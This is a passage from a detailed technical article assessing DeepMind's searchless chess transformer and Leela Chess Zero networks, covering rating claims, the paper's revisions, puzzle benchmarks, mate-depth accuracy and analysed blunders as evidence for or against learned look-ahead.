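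A fixed offset is probably too simple. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the engine Komodo, considers it reasonable that a gap of 5 points between two FIDE ratings corresponds to about 6 on Lichess, because blitz has fewer draws. If a FIDE rating of 2200 corresponds to between 2400 and 2500 on Lichess, as the critic guessed, then 2895 is 395 to 495 Lichess points higher. By Kaufman's ratio, that is about 330 to 410 FIDE points, which gives a FIDE rating between 2530 and 2610. This is above the threshold, but it depends on a guess, and an error of 120 points in the Lichess rating could push the lower end below 2500. A commenter who often plays on Lichess replied more confidently that most grandmasters have blitz ratings between 2600 and 2800 there.

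The critic also pointed out that DeepMind had recruited masters to comment on the games but hadn't tested the network against them. One of the paper's authors answered in the comments that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people ranging from beginners to grandmasters. The critic accepted this and added a note at the top of the post saying that, according to the authors' unpublished results, the bot is as good as described.

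These results are unpublished. The record of 2 losses in 365 games is hard to interpret without the opponents' ratings and the number of draws. If the network won all the other games, it performed about 900 rating points above its average opponent. If it drew 20 of them, the figure falls to about 590. The 6–0 result against a grandmaster is more informative. If two equal players never drew, a given player would win 6–0 in only one match out of 64. For that score to have even a 5% chance, the network would have to be about 75 points stronger than the grandmaster. However, the reply does not name the grandmaster or give a rating. The authors wrote elsewhere in the thread that the network had played several grandmasters and beaten "some", so 6–0 may be its best match rather than a typical one.

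The authors said they hadn't published more because of legal questions, because titled players don't like to lose in public, and because a meaningful result needs a great many games. They also claimed that many opponents rated around 1500 were much stronger players using fake accounts, which would make the network's rating too low. The critic asked whether the bot's games were available. Others could use them to check how strong the opponents were and count the draws.

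FIDE awards the grandmaster title for classical chess, which even a well-documented series of blitz wins would not test. In a classical game, a human has hours to calculate variations and check for blunders, but the transformer makes the same forward passes and chooses the same move however much time it has. A grandmaster who loses to it at blitz might therefore beat it in a slow game. Another commenter asked for matches at tournament speed against titled players, or at least a clear statement that the claim concerns blitz.

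Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their claim of grandmaster-level play currently holds against human opponents on Lichess, and that they have not tested the network under official tournament conditions. They also cannot rule out that people who play it repeatedly would find and exploit weaknesses, since it plays almost deterministically after the first five moves. On the available evidence, the network plays blitz at about the level of a grandmaster against people who don't prepare for it. Its level in classical chess is unknown.

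### What changed between the two versions

The first version of the paper, from February 2024, also claimed that the network was, as far as the authors knew, "currently the strongest chess engine without explicit search". Readers of the LessWrong post disputed this within days, pointing to the newer networks of Leela Chess Zero, whose developers regularly claimed grandmaster strength for the policy network alone. The first version mentioned that Leela often comes second in computer competitions, but it didn't test Leela's networks. The only other systems it tested without search were AlphaZero's networks, which dated from 2020, and a language model from OpenAI.

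In October 2024, Ruoss and colleagues published a revised version in which they added Leela, with and without search, and dropped the claim that their network is the strongest. They also changed the title to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Amortizing planning means doing the computation in advance, during training, so that choosing a move takes little computation. The new title doesn't mention playing strength and emphasizes what the network learned from Stockfish's search. The abstract still contains the rating of 2895 and, in brackets, the words "grandmaster level".

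The revision also makes a more cautious claim about catching up with Stockfish. In the first version, the researchers wrote that all their scaling experiments suggested a large enough network with enough data would eventually close the gap, though they did not promise it. The revised abstract says perfect distillation is still out of reach and presents ChessBench as a challenge for future research.

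Both versions of the paper give the same Lichess ratings, 2895 and 2299 for the largest network and 2054 for the smallest, although the team switched to smoothed labels in between. New games would be unlikely to produce the same three numbers, so the ratings most likely belong to the networks trained with the original one-bin labels. Since smoothing helped with puzzles, the revised network may be somewhat stronger than its published rating.

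## Leela Chess Zero's networks with and without search

Leela Chess Zero's networks learn from searches guided by earlier Leela networks, whereas DeepMind's transformer learned from Stockfish's searches. In competitions, Leela's networks are used with search, but they also play strongly without it. Comparing the same network's play with and without search directly measures how much explicit search contributes.

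### Training on the network's own searches

Leela plays games against itself on volunteers' computers, and a central server uses those games to improve the network, according to the documentation of Leela Chess Zero. As with AlphaZero, the results of the games train the value network and the searches train the policy network. Suppose a search of 600 simulations begins 420 times with one move, 120 times with another and 60 times with a third. The policy network's target for that position is then 70%, 20% and 10%, and training reduces

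−Σ π(m) log π̂(m),

where π(m) is the share of the search that went to move m and π̂(m) is the probability the network gives to it. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better games to learn from.

Leela's training targets, which record each move's share of the search visits, carry more information than the name of the best move, because a close second choice also gets a noticeable share. They carry less information about bad moves than DeepMind's labels do, because Leela's search drops those moves after a few visits, while Stockfish scored each one individually.

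Generating the games takes by far the most computation in this process. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) avoided this step in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* by training new networks on stored games from an older run, which had used a network of about 100 million parameters and 600 nodes of search per move. Their largest network was trained on 500 million games of roughly 200 positions each, or about 100 billion positions and some 6 × 10^13 searched nodes. Goldberg estimates that Stockfish evaluated more than 60 times as many positions to produce DeepMind's labels, though it spends far less computation on each one than Leela does.

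Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks in the same way for *Chessformer*. In early experiments, they found that a new transformer learned almost exactly as well from games played by convolutional networks, Leela's older type, as from games played by transformers. They conclude that the strength of the teacher, which plays with search, matters far more than the type of network it uses.

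The 2024 work trained its network to predict both the result of the game and an average of the search's later evaluations, weighted towards the near future with an expected depth of six. Predicting how the evaluation will soon change helps with the second target, so this training somewhat favours networks that represent what happens next. DeepMind's labels contain no such target, although a good Stockfish score also depends on what happens next.

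### What 400 simulations add

The revised DeepMind paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), includes a larger tournament in which AlphaZero and Leela each played in three ways. The ratings are on the scale that puts DeepMind's largest network at 2299, and the percentages are shares of 10,000 puzzles solved:

| System | Policy network | Value network | 400 simulations |
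|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
| Leela | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |

Only the first column is strictly free of search, because choosing a move with the value network requires trying every legal move. AlphaZero gains 693 points from the first column to the last, and Leela gains 566. A 566-point lead predicts that Leela with search would score about 96% against the same network without it.

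Most of Leela's gain from search comes from looking beyond the player's own move. Evaluating every legal move takes about 30 forward passes instead of one and adds 126 Elo points. Running 400 simulations takes about 13 times as many passes as that and adds another 440 points. Tree search can follow a promising line through the opponent's replies, whereas evaluating every legal move uses most of its passes on moves no player would consider.

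Stockfish also plays better when it can divide its time freely among moves. The Stockfish oracle, which spends a fixed 50 milliseconds on every legal move, was rated 2711 in this tournament. With 1.5 seconds per position to divide freely, about the same total time, Stockfish was rated 2935, which is 636 points above DeepMind's network.

These gaps limit how much search the networks could be doing internally, but they don't measure it. Leela's policy network plays much weaker chess in one pass than it does when guiding 400 explicit simulations. That large gain doesn't show that the network does no searching of its own, because a program that already looks four half-moves ahead also gets much stronger when it looks eight ahead.

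A smaller gain from adding search also doesn't show that a network has started to search internally. Search adds 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's, a difference about as large as the combined margins of error. Even a real difference could arise because Leela's network judges positions better, leaving less for the search to correct. Leela's value network, at 2418, comes within 52 points of AlphaZero with its full search. Better judgement can therefore make up for nearly all of an older engine's search, whether that judgement comes from patterns or from something like calculation.

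### The network DeepMind tested was a transformer

Ruoss and colleagues describe T82, the Leela network in their tournament, as convolutional, with 768 filters and 15 blocks. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring squares, whereas a transformer can pass it directly between any two squares. The distinction matters because nearly everything researchers know about look-ahead in chess networks comes from T82.

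The description is almost certainly wrong. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* gives the file's full name as T82-768x15x24h, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains the numbers: 768 values per square, 15 transformer layers and 24 attention heads, which let squares exchange information. It also identifies T82 as the network studied by Jenner and colleagues, who describe it as a transformer with 109 million parameters. The download page may explain the mistake, because it lists all its networks, including transformers, under the headings "Filters" and "Blocks", which are the terms Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology* uses for the older convolutional design.

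The ratings support the same conclusion. In a later tournament rated on the same scale, a convolutional network that Leela had used in competitions reached only 2096 when playing from its policy, nearly 200 points below T82.

DeepMind's tournament therefore compared two transformers. T82 has about 40% as many parameters as DeepMind's largest network, but its policy network scored about the same (2292 against 2299 Elo) with one forward pass per move instead of about 30. The correction also connects the tournament to the work of Jenner's group, who looked for look-ahead in a network whose strength without search is known and is about equal to that of DeepMind's.

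### Building the geometry of chess into a transformer

Leela's developers stopped using convolution because it carries information slowly across the board. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* points out that information takes at least seven steps to travel between the opposite corners a1 and h8, even though a bishop can cross that diagonal in one move.

Leela's transformers use 64 tokens, one for each square. Each token holds the piece on its square in the current position and the previous seven, along with castling rights and whether a position has repeated. These networks can therefore detect repetitions, which DeepMind's can't.

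In every layer, each attention head decides how much information square i should take from square j. It computes a score

e_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + b_ij,

and the scores for all 64 squares become weights that add up to 1. The vectors q_i and k_j, each of length d, come from the current contents of the two squares, so the first term can pick out, say, an undefended knight. The second term, b_ij, depends on where the squares lie. In a language model such a term usually makes distant words count for less, which suits chess badly, since a rook on a1 may matter more to a8 than to b2.

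Leela's developers let the network learn a separate b_ij for every pair of squares, and they report that it then played as if it were 50% larger. Next they let b_ij change with the position. The network compresses the whole board into a short vector and generates 64 × 64 = 4,096 values from it for each head, so it can weaken the bias along a long diagonal when pawns block the centre and strengthen it when the centre opens. They estimate that this helped as much as another 50% increase in size. Monroe and colleagues call the mechanism Geometric Attention Bias. In one of their examples, White has a rook on c1 and Black has a pinned knight on c5. The first term highlights several important pieces, the second highlights the squares a rook's move away from c1, and the sum singles out the knight.

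Among small networks that differed only in how they encoded position, the one with the adaptive bias was 83 Elo points stronger and scored 3.2 percentage points higher on puzzles than the one with the simplest method, which only labels each token with its square. A network with about 60% of the parameters could match the simplest method's results.

They also attribute part of DeepMind's weaker results to rotary embeddings, which weaken attention between tokens far apart in the text. However, Ruoss and colleagues write that they used learned positional encodings. If so, the criticism of rotary embeddings doesn't apply, but learned encodings of this kind are still the simplest method in the comparison, so the broader point about geometry may well hold.

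The developers' own figures show how far these changes carried the networks. They measure policy strength relative to T78, their strongest convolutional network:

| Network | Date | Parameters | Policy Elo relative to T78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | 194.5 million | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 million | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 million | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 million | +179 |
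| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 million | +270 |

BT2 introduced the adaptive bias and used more attention heads. BT4 is mainly a larger version of BT3.

### Strength and computation

The name "Chessformer" refers to two slightly different designs. Monroe and Chalmers's network has 243 million parameters and learns fixed vectors for each pair of squares. Its policy earned a rating of 2347 in 1,000 games against DeepMind's largest network. The 2026 network has 191 million parameters and uses the adaptive bias. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) identify this second network as the released BT4, and its size and compute requirements match BT4's.

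Monroe and colleagues entered it in a tournament with 200 games per pairing:

| Network | How it chooses | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billion operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 270 million | Values of all moves | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Chessformer, 191 million | Policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, 191 million | Values of all moves | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Convolutional, 195 million | Policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
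| Convolutional, 195 million | Values of all moves | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |

The Chessformer's policy should score about 61% against DeepMind's network while using 56 times less computation. The actual difference in computation is larger, because the table assumes 20 legal moves per position and DeepMind's positions average 29.

Replacing Leela's convolutional network with the Chessformer gains 278 rating points without search, but only a little over 100 with search, as measured in matches of 2,000 games using the full engine. Search evidently corrects some of the weaker network's mistakes, although draws between very strong engines also narrow the rating gap. The gain with search was still large by the standards of computer chess. With Chessformer networks, Leela won three events of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading series of online engine tournaments, including a knockout cup in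 which it beat Stockfish in the final.

Puzzle scores also track playing strength only loosely in these results. Monroe and Chalmers' smallest network, with 6 million parameters, is rated about 100 points higher than DeepMind's 9-million-parameter network (2105 against 2007), yet it solves only 65.3% of the puzzles, while DeepMind's solves 85.5%. Puzzles usually demand exact tactics, while most decisions in a game are about small improvements. A high puzzle score is therefore better evidence of tactical skill than of general strength.

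### Fortresses, a trapped rook and a king's walk

Monroe and Chalmers present three positions as signs that their network understands chess in a more human way than conventional engines do. In one, from a game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive set-up the stronger side can't break down. One move, Kg7, kept the draw. The 243-million-parameter network gives that move a probability of 92.8% and rates a draw as 76.3% likely. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still put its advantage at seven pawns, and its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves.

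Fortresses look like a case where recognising a type of position beats searching. The stronger side keeps its extra material, so every line Stockfish searches ends with a material count in that side's favour. Leela's value network learns from game results, and fortresses end in draws. A network trained on Stockfish's scores would learn Stockfish's mistake. DeepMind's formula converts an evaluation of seven pawns into a winning chance of about 93%, even if the position is a drawn fortress.

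In another game against Stockfish, Leela, playing Black, advanced a pawn to b4 and trapped a white rook on b3. The network ranks this move first, with a probability of 37%. Monroe and Chalmers then removed White's pawn from b2, so the trap no longer worked. The move's probability fell to under 5%, and the estimated chance of a black win fell from 40.3% to 17.1%, although Black was now a pawn better off. The network evidently responds to whether the b2 pawn is there to make the trap work. It might do so by looking ahead to the rook's escape, or simply by detecting which squares the rook can reach.

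The last example comes from a game in which the English grandmaster Nigel Short marched his king up the board to help give mate. The network picks each of White's king moves. It trained on Leela's games against itself, so it is unlikely to have memorised this one. But it was given the actual position before each move, and by the later moves the king was most of the way there. Monroe and Chalmers call this long-term planning, but that claim would need evidence that the network's first king move already took the destination into account. All three positions are also hand-picked, with no count of similar positions where the network failed.

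### Was DeepMind's result new?

Some readers disputed DeepMind's first claim by pointing to Leela's networks, and the Leela project ran its own test, *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network*. A community member gave Leela's networks 1,000 Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800 and compared the results with the figures in DeepMind's paper. When both sides chose moves by value, the newest Leela networks did clearly better. Leela's BT4 network also solved more puzzles using only its policy than DeepMind's network did by scoring every move.

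The test is informal because the two sides solved different samples of puzzles and the project was judging its own work. A later comparison on a shared set of 10,000 puzzles of all levels supports the claim for value play (97.2% against 94.2%) but not for the policy, which scored slightly lower.

BT4 appeared in the same month as DeepMind's paper, so who came first depends on earlier networks. The convolutional network in the 2026 tournament matches T78 in size and compute requirements. If it is T78, BT3's policy would rate roughly 2096 + 179 = 2275 on DeepMind's scale, by the developers' figures. This estimate combines results from different tests and could easily be off by 50 points. Still, it suggests that by October 2023 Leela had a network that was about as strong as DeepMind's when using a single forward pass, and probably stronger if it also tried every legal move, as DeepMind's does.

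Ruoss and colleagues concede in the revised version that Leela's networks have higher ratings without search than their own. They add that the Leela project explicitly aims for strong play and uses adaptations specific to chess to pursue it. Their own contribution is achieving strong play with a nearly standard transformer and a fixed, published set of labels.

They also measured their network against people, but few such results exist for Leela's networks. The only one for BT4 without search comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which reports five wins in five games against a human rated above 2100. Leaving draws aside, a player only about 35 points stronger than that opponent would have a 5% chance of the same score. The title's use of "grandmaster" therefore has to be based on comparisons with other programs. Miłosz and colleagues describe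 searchless networks as a group as having "master" strength, not grandmaster strength.

### Training BT4 to play without search

BT4's policy learned to imitate a search, which is not quite the same as learning to play well without one. Miłosz and colleagues point to two differences. The number of visits a move receives in the search is a noisy guide to which move wins most often for a player that can't search. The training games were also played with search, which leads to different positions than playing without it.

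They tried to remove both by letting BT4 play itself with no search at all. After each move, the method compares the value network's estimates before and after. If v(s) is the expected score of the player to move in position s, and s′ is the position after the move, then

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s).

Suppose the player's expected score is 0.60 before the move, and the opponent's is 0.35 after it. Then A = (1 − 0.35) − 0.60 = +0.05, and training makes the move more likely. A penalty keeps the network from abandoning moves that the original BT4 rated highly.

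After 2,000 training steps, the best version gained 16.6 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8.3. Miłosz and colleagues caution that the gain is partly luck, because they picked the best of many configurations. It is small compared with the 92 points that separate BT4's policy from its value network in the 2026 tournament, and tiny compared with the hundreds of points that explicit search adds. Longer training might recover more, but there is little evidence so far that most of the gap comes from imitating the wrong target.

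An analysis of BT4's failures suggests why search helps so much. In 71% of the puzzles that BT4's policy gets wrong, it ranks the correct move second. A program that plays only the top choice fails these puzzles, while a tree search can explore both moves and their consequences. Self-play moved some of these second-ranked moves to first place, but it recovered none of the solutions to which BT4 had given a probability below about 5%.

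A network's tactical skill can improve while its play becomes much weaker. Another copy of BT4, trained directly on puzzles as a control, solved 96.8% of a set of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, but lost 258 Elo points in play.

### Networks trained to search or plan openly

The networks described so far all learned from the results of searches, but none had to produce a line of play. Dionisopoulos and colleagues tried to train this directly by teaching chess to a general language model with 7 billion parameters, using several kinds of text. One kind gave only the best move. Another gave the best line for the next four to six half-moves, followed by the expected change in evaluation. A third described an alpha-beta search in words, including moves, replies, values and the reasons for dropping a branch.

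After reinforcement learning, the models trained on best lines did about as well as those trained on single moves. Their written reasoning also matched the moves they played, while the single-move models' reasoning often didn't. Training on written-out searches made the model worse. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect that such text has too few moves and evaluations among stock phrases the model can memorise. If so, the problem is the format, and the result is little evidence of whether a network could learn to search from a more compact record.

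Other systems replace the tree with something the network can process with less computation. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) represents positions as points in a high-dimensional space and treats planning as movement through that space. Miłosz and colleagues also list 2025 work by Ye and colleagues among systems that replace tree search with a fixed, shallow procedure. Such a procedure is still a small explicit search if a program outside the network runs it, evaluates the resulting positions and uses those evaluations to pick a move.

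A more radical attempt is Nous, an engine that drafts a whole line of play, then goes back and changes earlier moves if the line ends badly. *Introducing Nous*, an account by its developer, Pebblebed, compares this to how grandmasters revise a plan and reports a rating of around 1600 Elo over roughly 2,000 games. That is the level of a solid club player and appears far below BT4 or DeepMind's transformer, though ratings from different pools are not directly comparable. The systems differ in too many ways for this gap to be evidence against planning itself.

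## Mistakes in long tactical lines

A network that never looks ahead should make mistakes when a move is good only because of what happens several moves later. In a well-known example, Black's king is on h8 behind pawns on g7 and h7, with a rook on f8. White has a queen on c4 and a knight on h6. White checks the king by moving the queen to g8. The king can't take the queen because the knight guards g8, so the rook has to. The rook now blocks the king's only free square and no longer protects f7, so the knight gives checkmate there.

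After two half-moves, White has lost a queen for nothing, which is worth 9 points on Shannon's count. On the third, White's knight moves to f7 and gives checkmate. If Black also had a bishop on e8, it would take the knight on the fourth half-move, and White would have lost both a queen and a knight. DeepMind's transformer has to give the same queen move a value near 100% in the first position and near 0% in the second.

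A network could get both right without calculating, by learning what this finish looks like and which pieces spoil it. Players call the finish a smothered mate, and Lichess' *Puzzle Themes* lists 24,608 puzzles with one. Learning such patterns gets harder as lines get longer, because each one becomes rarer and more details can spoil it.

### What DeepMind's puzzle score measures

The revised DeepMind paper reports these results on 10,000 Lichess puzzles:

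| System | Puzzles solved | Puzzles failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 270 million parameters | 95.4% | 460 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 95.6% | 440 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 99.6% | 40 |
| Stockfish oracle | 99.8% | 20 |

The 20-puzzle difference between DeepMind's network and AlphaZero could easily be due to chance, but the network fails 23 times as often as the oracle, the engine used to train it, and that gap is too large to be chance. Memorization explains almost none of the network's score. Ruoss and colleagues found only 1.33% of the starting positions in the training data, and if the network had solved all of those from memory, it would still have solved 95.3% of the rest. However, many of the puzzles must be fairly easy, because the first version of the paper reports that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model from OpenAI, solved 66.5% of them.

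The network solves a puzzle only if it plays every move of the published solution, but it chooses those moves one at a time. After each reply by the opponent, the program gives the network the new board and runs a fresh forward pass for every legal move. The first decision therefore tests the whole line, and each later decision tests only the moves that remain. In the smothered mate, the second decision is a checkmate in one move.

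The score therefore says less about long lines than it seems to. If a three-move puzzle were three independent tries with the same chance of success, a score of 95.4% would mean a success rate of

0.954^(1/3) ≈ 98.4%

per move. If the network instead made all its mistakes on the first move, its success rate there would be 95.4% and every later move would be perfect. The second picture is probably nearer the truth, since the first move is usually the hardest, but a score for whole puzzles can't confirm it.

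Most puzzles are also short. Of the 6.35 million that Lichess lists by length, 15% take one move, 51% take two, 26% take three and 8% take four or more. If DeepMind's sample has a similar mix, about 800 of its 10,000 puzzles take at least four moves. The network could fail more than half of those and still score 95.4% if it solved all the others.

The exact-match rule may count some moves as failures even though they aren't tactical mistakes. About 31% of Lichess puzzles end in checkmate. Since DeepMind's labels don't favour quick mates, the network may play a slower mate than the published solution. This fails the puzzle but still wins the game. Using Stockfish to check whether each wrong move gave away the advantage would give a better count.

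### Difficulty is not the same as depth

The puzzles in DeepMind's test have ratings from 399 to 2867, which Lichess calculates from how often people solve them. Ruoss and colleagues grouped the puzzles into bands of 200 rating points. The oracle came first in every band, and they rank Leela with search next, then AlphaZero with search, then their own network.

Any solver that finds the same puzzles hard as people do will solve a smaller share of them as their ratings rise. If we treat each puzzle as an opponent, then by the Elo formula a solver rated 2400 should solve 99.7% of puzzles rated 1400, half of those rated 2400 and 9% of those rated 2800. An average over all puzzles can hide this drop because very hard puzzles are rare. *Analysing the 125,262 puzzles in the lichess puzzle set* (2018) covers an older collection, in which the median rating is 1410 and 80% of the puzzles are rated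 between 1040 and 2160.

To measure how depth affects a network's accuracy, an experimenter has to sort puzzles by the length of the solution, not by rating. One analysis found that harder puzzles need more calculation on average but vary enormously in depth. A two-move puzzle can have a high rating because its first move looks absurd to people, while a five-move puzzle can be easy if each check leaves only one reply. Lower accuracy on higher-rated puzzles therefore wouldn't show that long lines are the problem.

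### Mates in one to five moves

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines the policy of Leela's BT4 network on Lichess mate puzzles. It uses 20,000 positions for each length from mate in one to mate in four, and 5,000 for mate in five because few such puzzles exist.

| Puzzle | Half-moves to mate | BT4's accuracy | First-move accuracy, if the whole line must be right |
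|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in 1 | 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Mate in 2 | 3 | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Mate in 3 | 5 | 89.0% | 91.8% |
| Mate in 4 | 7 | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mate in 5 | 9 | 70.7% | 91.1% |

The last column is a rough estimate of accuracy on the first move. After the correct first move and the reply, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If a solution counts only when every move is right, the accuracy for a mate in n moves is the accuracy on its first move times the accuracy for a mate in n − 1. For mate in five, that gives a first-move accuracy of 70.7% / 77.6% ≈ 91.1%. The calculation assumes that the rest of a long puzzle is as hard as an ordinary shorter one, which is doubtful. If BT4 had to find only the first move, the third column already shows its first-move accuracy.

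However the puzzles are scored, BT4 gets clearly worse between mate in one and mate in four. From four to five, its first-move accuracy either keeps falling or recovers slightly, depending on the scoring. The samples are large enough that chance explains little of this, with standard errors of 0.3 percentage points for mate in four and 0.6 for mate in five.

The same results list 93.2% for "All", which can't be the average over these positions because that is 89.6%. The figure probably covers puzzles of every kind, since it is close to the 93.5% and 93.9% that other researchers measured for BT4 on mixed puzzles. The network solves 93% overall but fails more than a quarter of the mates in five, so a general puzzle score can hide a much weaker result on long mates.

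Some of these failures may be moves that also win. Leela's value network learns from game results, which count a mate in five the same as a win thirty moves later. A position with a long mate often has another winning move, such as taking a queen, and BT4 may prefer it. This is less likely to explain BT4's failures on mate in one, where it misses about 80 of the 20,000 positions. The researchers trace one missed mate in one through the network's layers.

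The pattern of decline rules out the possibility that BT4 examines every line to a depth of five half-moves and nothing beyond. A network that did so would solve the mates in one, two and three almost perfectly, then drop sharply at mate in four. BT4 shows no such drop. It already fails 11% of the mates in three and still solves most of the mates in five.

A more selective search could produce this gradual decline. If it followed only a few promising moves at each step, it might discard the right one, and longer lines would give it more chances to do so. Pattern recognition would also produce a gradual decline, because long combinations are rarer. Lichess has 912,293 puzzles with mate in one and 6,387 with mate in five or more. The games used to train a network probably have a similar imbalance, so they contain far fewer examples of any particular long mate.

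BT4's 70.7% accuracy on mates in nine half-moves doesn't prove that it calculates nine half-moves ahead. Long forced mates usually start with a check, and most positions offer only a few. A player who chose at random among three checks would find the first move a third of the time, and a simple rule for choosing the most dangerous check might do much better. Unless such a rule is tested on the same positions, it's hard to say how much of BT4's accuracy can be explained only by looking ahead.

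### What puzzles leave out

A human solving a puzzle knows that it contains a winning idea and looks for one. The network isn't told this, but it benefits from the way puzzles are selected. If a puzzle's solution is a sacrifice, the sacrifice works. A network that overrates sacrifices will therefore find many solutions, and the test contains few positions where overrating them leads to a wrong move.

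This matters particularly for DeepMind's network, whose aggressive style works less well against engines that are good at tactics, as Ruoss and colleagues note. A test of judgement would pair each sound sacrifice with a similar one that fails. In the smothered mate, for example, the bishop on e8 makes the sacrifice fail. A network that always sacrifices would then get exactly half the positions right.

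Most solutions also consist of forcing moves. Lichess calls a move quiet if it gives no check, captures nothing and makes no immediate threat to capture, and it tags only 261,064 puzzles, or 4%, as having such a move. A rule that considers checks and captures first can therefore ignore most of the legal moves in a typical puzzle and still keep the right one. Quiet moves are hard for this kind of rule, and also harder for a search because the opponent can answer them in many ways.

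Another 6% of the puzzles have the tag "defensive move", for a precise move that avoids losing material or some other advantage. Players often face this kind of decision in ordinary games, when they have to reject a capture because of the opponent's possible reply. Puzzle accuracy is a poor measure of how often a network fails to do that.

### The bishop capture that lost a piece

Ruoss and colleagues publish a game in which their network, playing Black against another program, failed in this way. Before Black's 21st move, each side had a queen, two rooks, three minor pieces (bishops or knights) and six pawns. White had its king on g1, its queen on f3, and pawns on f2, g3 and h3. The network's bishop on c8 had a clear diagonal to h3.

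The network took the pawn on h3 with its bishop. The pawn looked undefended because White's pawn on g3 stood between it and White's queen. White then pushed the g3 pawn to g4, which opened the queen's line to the bishop and blocked the bishop's retreat. The bishop could still move to g2 or f1 or take the pawn on g4, but White could capture it on any of those squares. The network advanced a pawn to f5, and White took the bishop.

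Shannon's material count shows where the problem becomes visible, here from Black's side:

| Half-move | Move | Material for Black |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bishop takes h3 | +1 |
| 2 | White pawn to g4 | +1 |
| 3 | Black pawn to f5 | +1 |
| 4 | Queen takes bishop | −2 |
| 5 | Black pawn takes g4 | −1 |
| 6 | Queen takes g4 | −2 |

A program that counted material after one, two or three half-moves would rate the capture as good. Playing out the captures available right after Bxh3 wouldn't reveal the problem, because no white piece can take the bishop until the pawn has moved. A search of four half-moves that included g4 would find it. White kept the extra piece and gave checkmate on move 61.

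The network had evidently not learned to recognise from the board that this capture loses material. Random move selection does not explain the mistake, because the program randomises only the first five moves of a game. Stockfish's labels are also unlikely to be at fault. In 50 milliseconds, Stockfish can easily find a loss of material at the fourth half-move, so the training data should have included low values for captures of this kind.

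The blunder is consistent with both learned search and pattern recognition. If the network has a learned search, in this position it either stopped before the fourth half-move or left out the pawn's advance. If it relies on patterns, it may have given more weight to an undefended pawn next to the enemy king than to the rarer feature that made it a trap. Lichess tags 73,694 puzzles, about 1% of its collection, with "trapped piece", compared with 836,007 tagged as forks.

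### One blunder per lost game

The masters used this game to illustrate their finding that the network usually loses to bots because of a single tactical blunder. Ruoss and colleagues call the analysis anecdotal and don't say how many games the masters examined. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* puts the masters' FIDE ratings at about 2150, which is high enough to spot a lost bishop but well below the level Ruoss and colleagues claim for the network.

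A success rate of 95.4% leaves plenty of room for such losses. Suppose a game contains ten moments as difficult as an average puzzle, and the network handles each one independently. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.954^10 ≈ 38%.

The same calculation gives 2% for the oracle, whose puzzle accuracy is 99.8%. The number ten is only an assumption, and opponents don't punish every mistake, but small differences in accuracy add up over a game. These differences contribute to the gap between the network's ratings among humans and among bots, though they can't explain most of it.

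In *The Google Searchless chess engine*, grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2024) describes similar play by an earlier Leela network that was limited to evaluating one position per move. He scored 78% against it in a 101-game match, which by the Elo formula made him about 220 points stronger. The network handled sharp openings full of tactics while he waited for a blunder, and he judged it to be a player of around 2450 to 2550 strength, "albeit a rather unreliable one". He also looked at DeepMind's published games and found their active style quite similar.

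Sadler attributes Leela's blunders to a lack of calculation, but his match can't show whether the network did some calculation internally. The sharp games Leela won count as evidence as much as its blunders do.

DeepMind's network also played some long tactical lines correctly. Against a human with a blitz rating of 2145, it gave up two pawns, which left White's bishop unable to stop another pawn from becoming a queen. Stockfish's analysis supported its play throughout the sequence. The network may have calculated the pawn's advance, or it may have learned which arrangements of pawns a bishop can't stop. Neither one selected example nor one blunder is enough to show which.

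### A change of mind after one move

Another published game gives more direct evidence of how far ahead the network looked. Playing Black, it captured a knight on b4 with its rook on move 18 and evaluated the position as better for Black. Stockfish evaluated it as better for White and recommended a different move. The masters analysed the position and agreed with Stockfish. After White recaptured, the network's next evaluation also favoured White.

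The line continued with Black's knight taking the second white knight on b4. White's queen then gave check from a4 while attacking the black knight, and took the knight two half-moves later. Black had given up a rook and a knight for two knights, a loss of two points. The queen's check was the fourth half-move of the line when the network chose the rook capture, but only the second when the network changed its evaluation. That may explain the change, though the masters don't give a reason. The network still won the game.

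An effective search would have avoided this inconsistency by considering White's obvious recapture, evaluating the resulting position and using that value for the rook capture. The network made the better evaluation once it received that position as input, so on move 18 it either didn't represent the position or evaluated it less accurately.

This case suggests that the network hasn't learned a search as good as an explicit one, but it may still have learned a weaker one. An explicit search runs the full network on each new position. A search inside a single forward pass would have only the layers left after working out the recapture to evaluate what follows, so its evaluation would probably be cruder. Stronger evidence would come from thousands of positions. An experimenter could compare the network's value for each chosen move with its evaluation after the opponent's best reply, and check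 whether the disagreements are largest where the reply starts a tactic.

### Errors that would separate the readings

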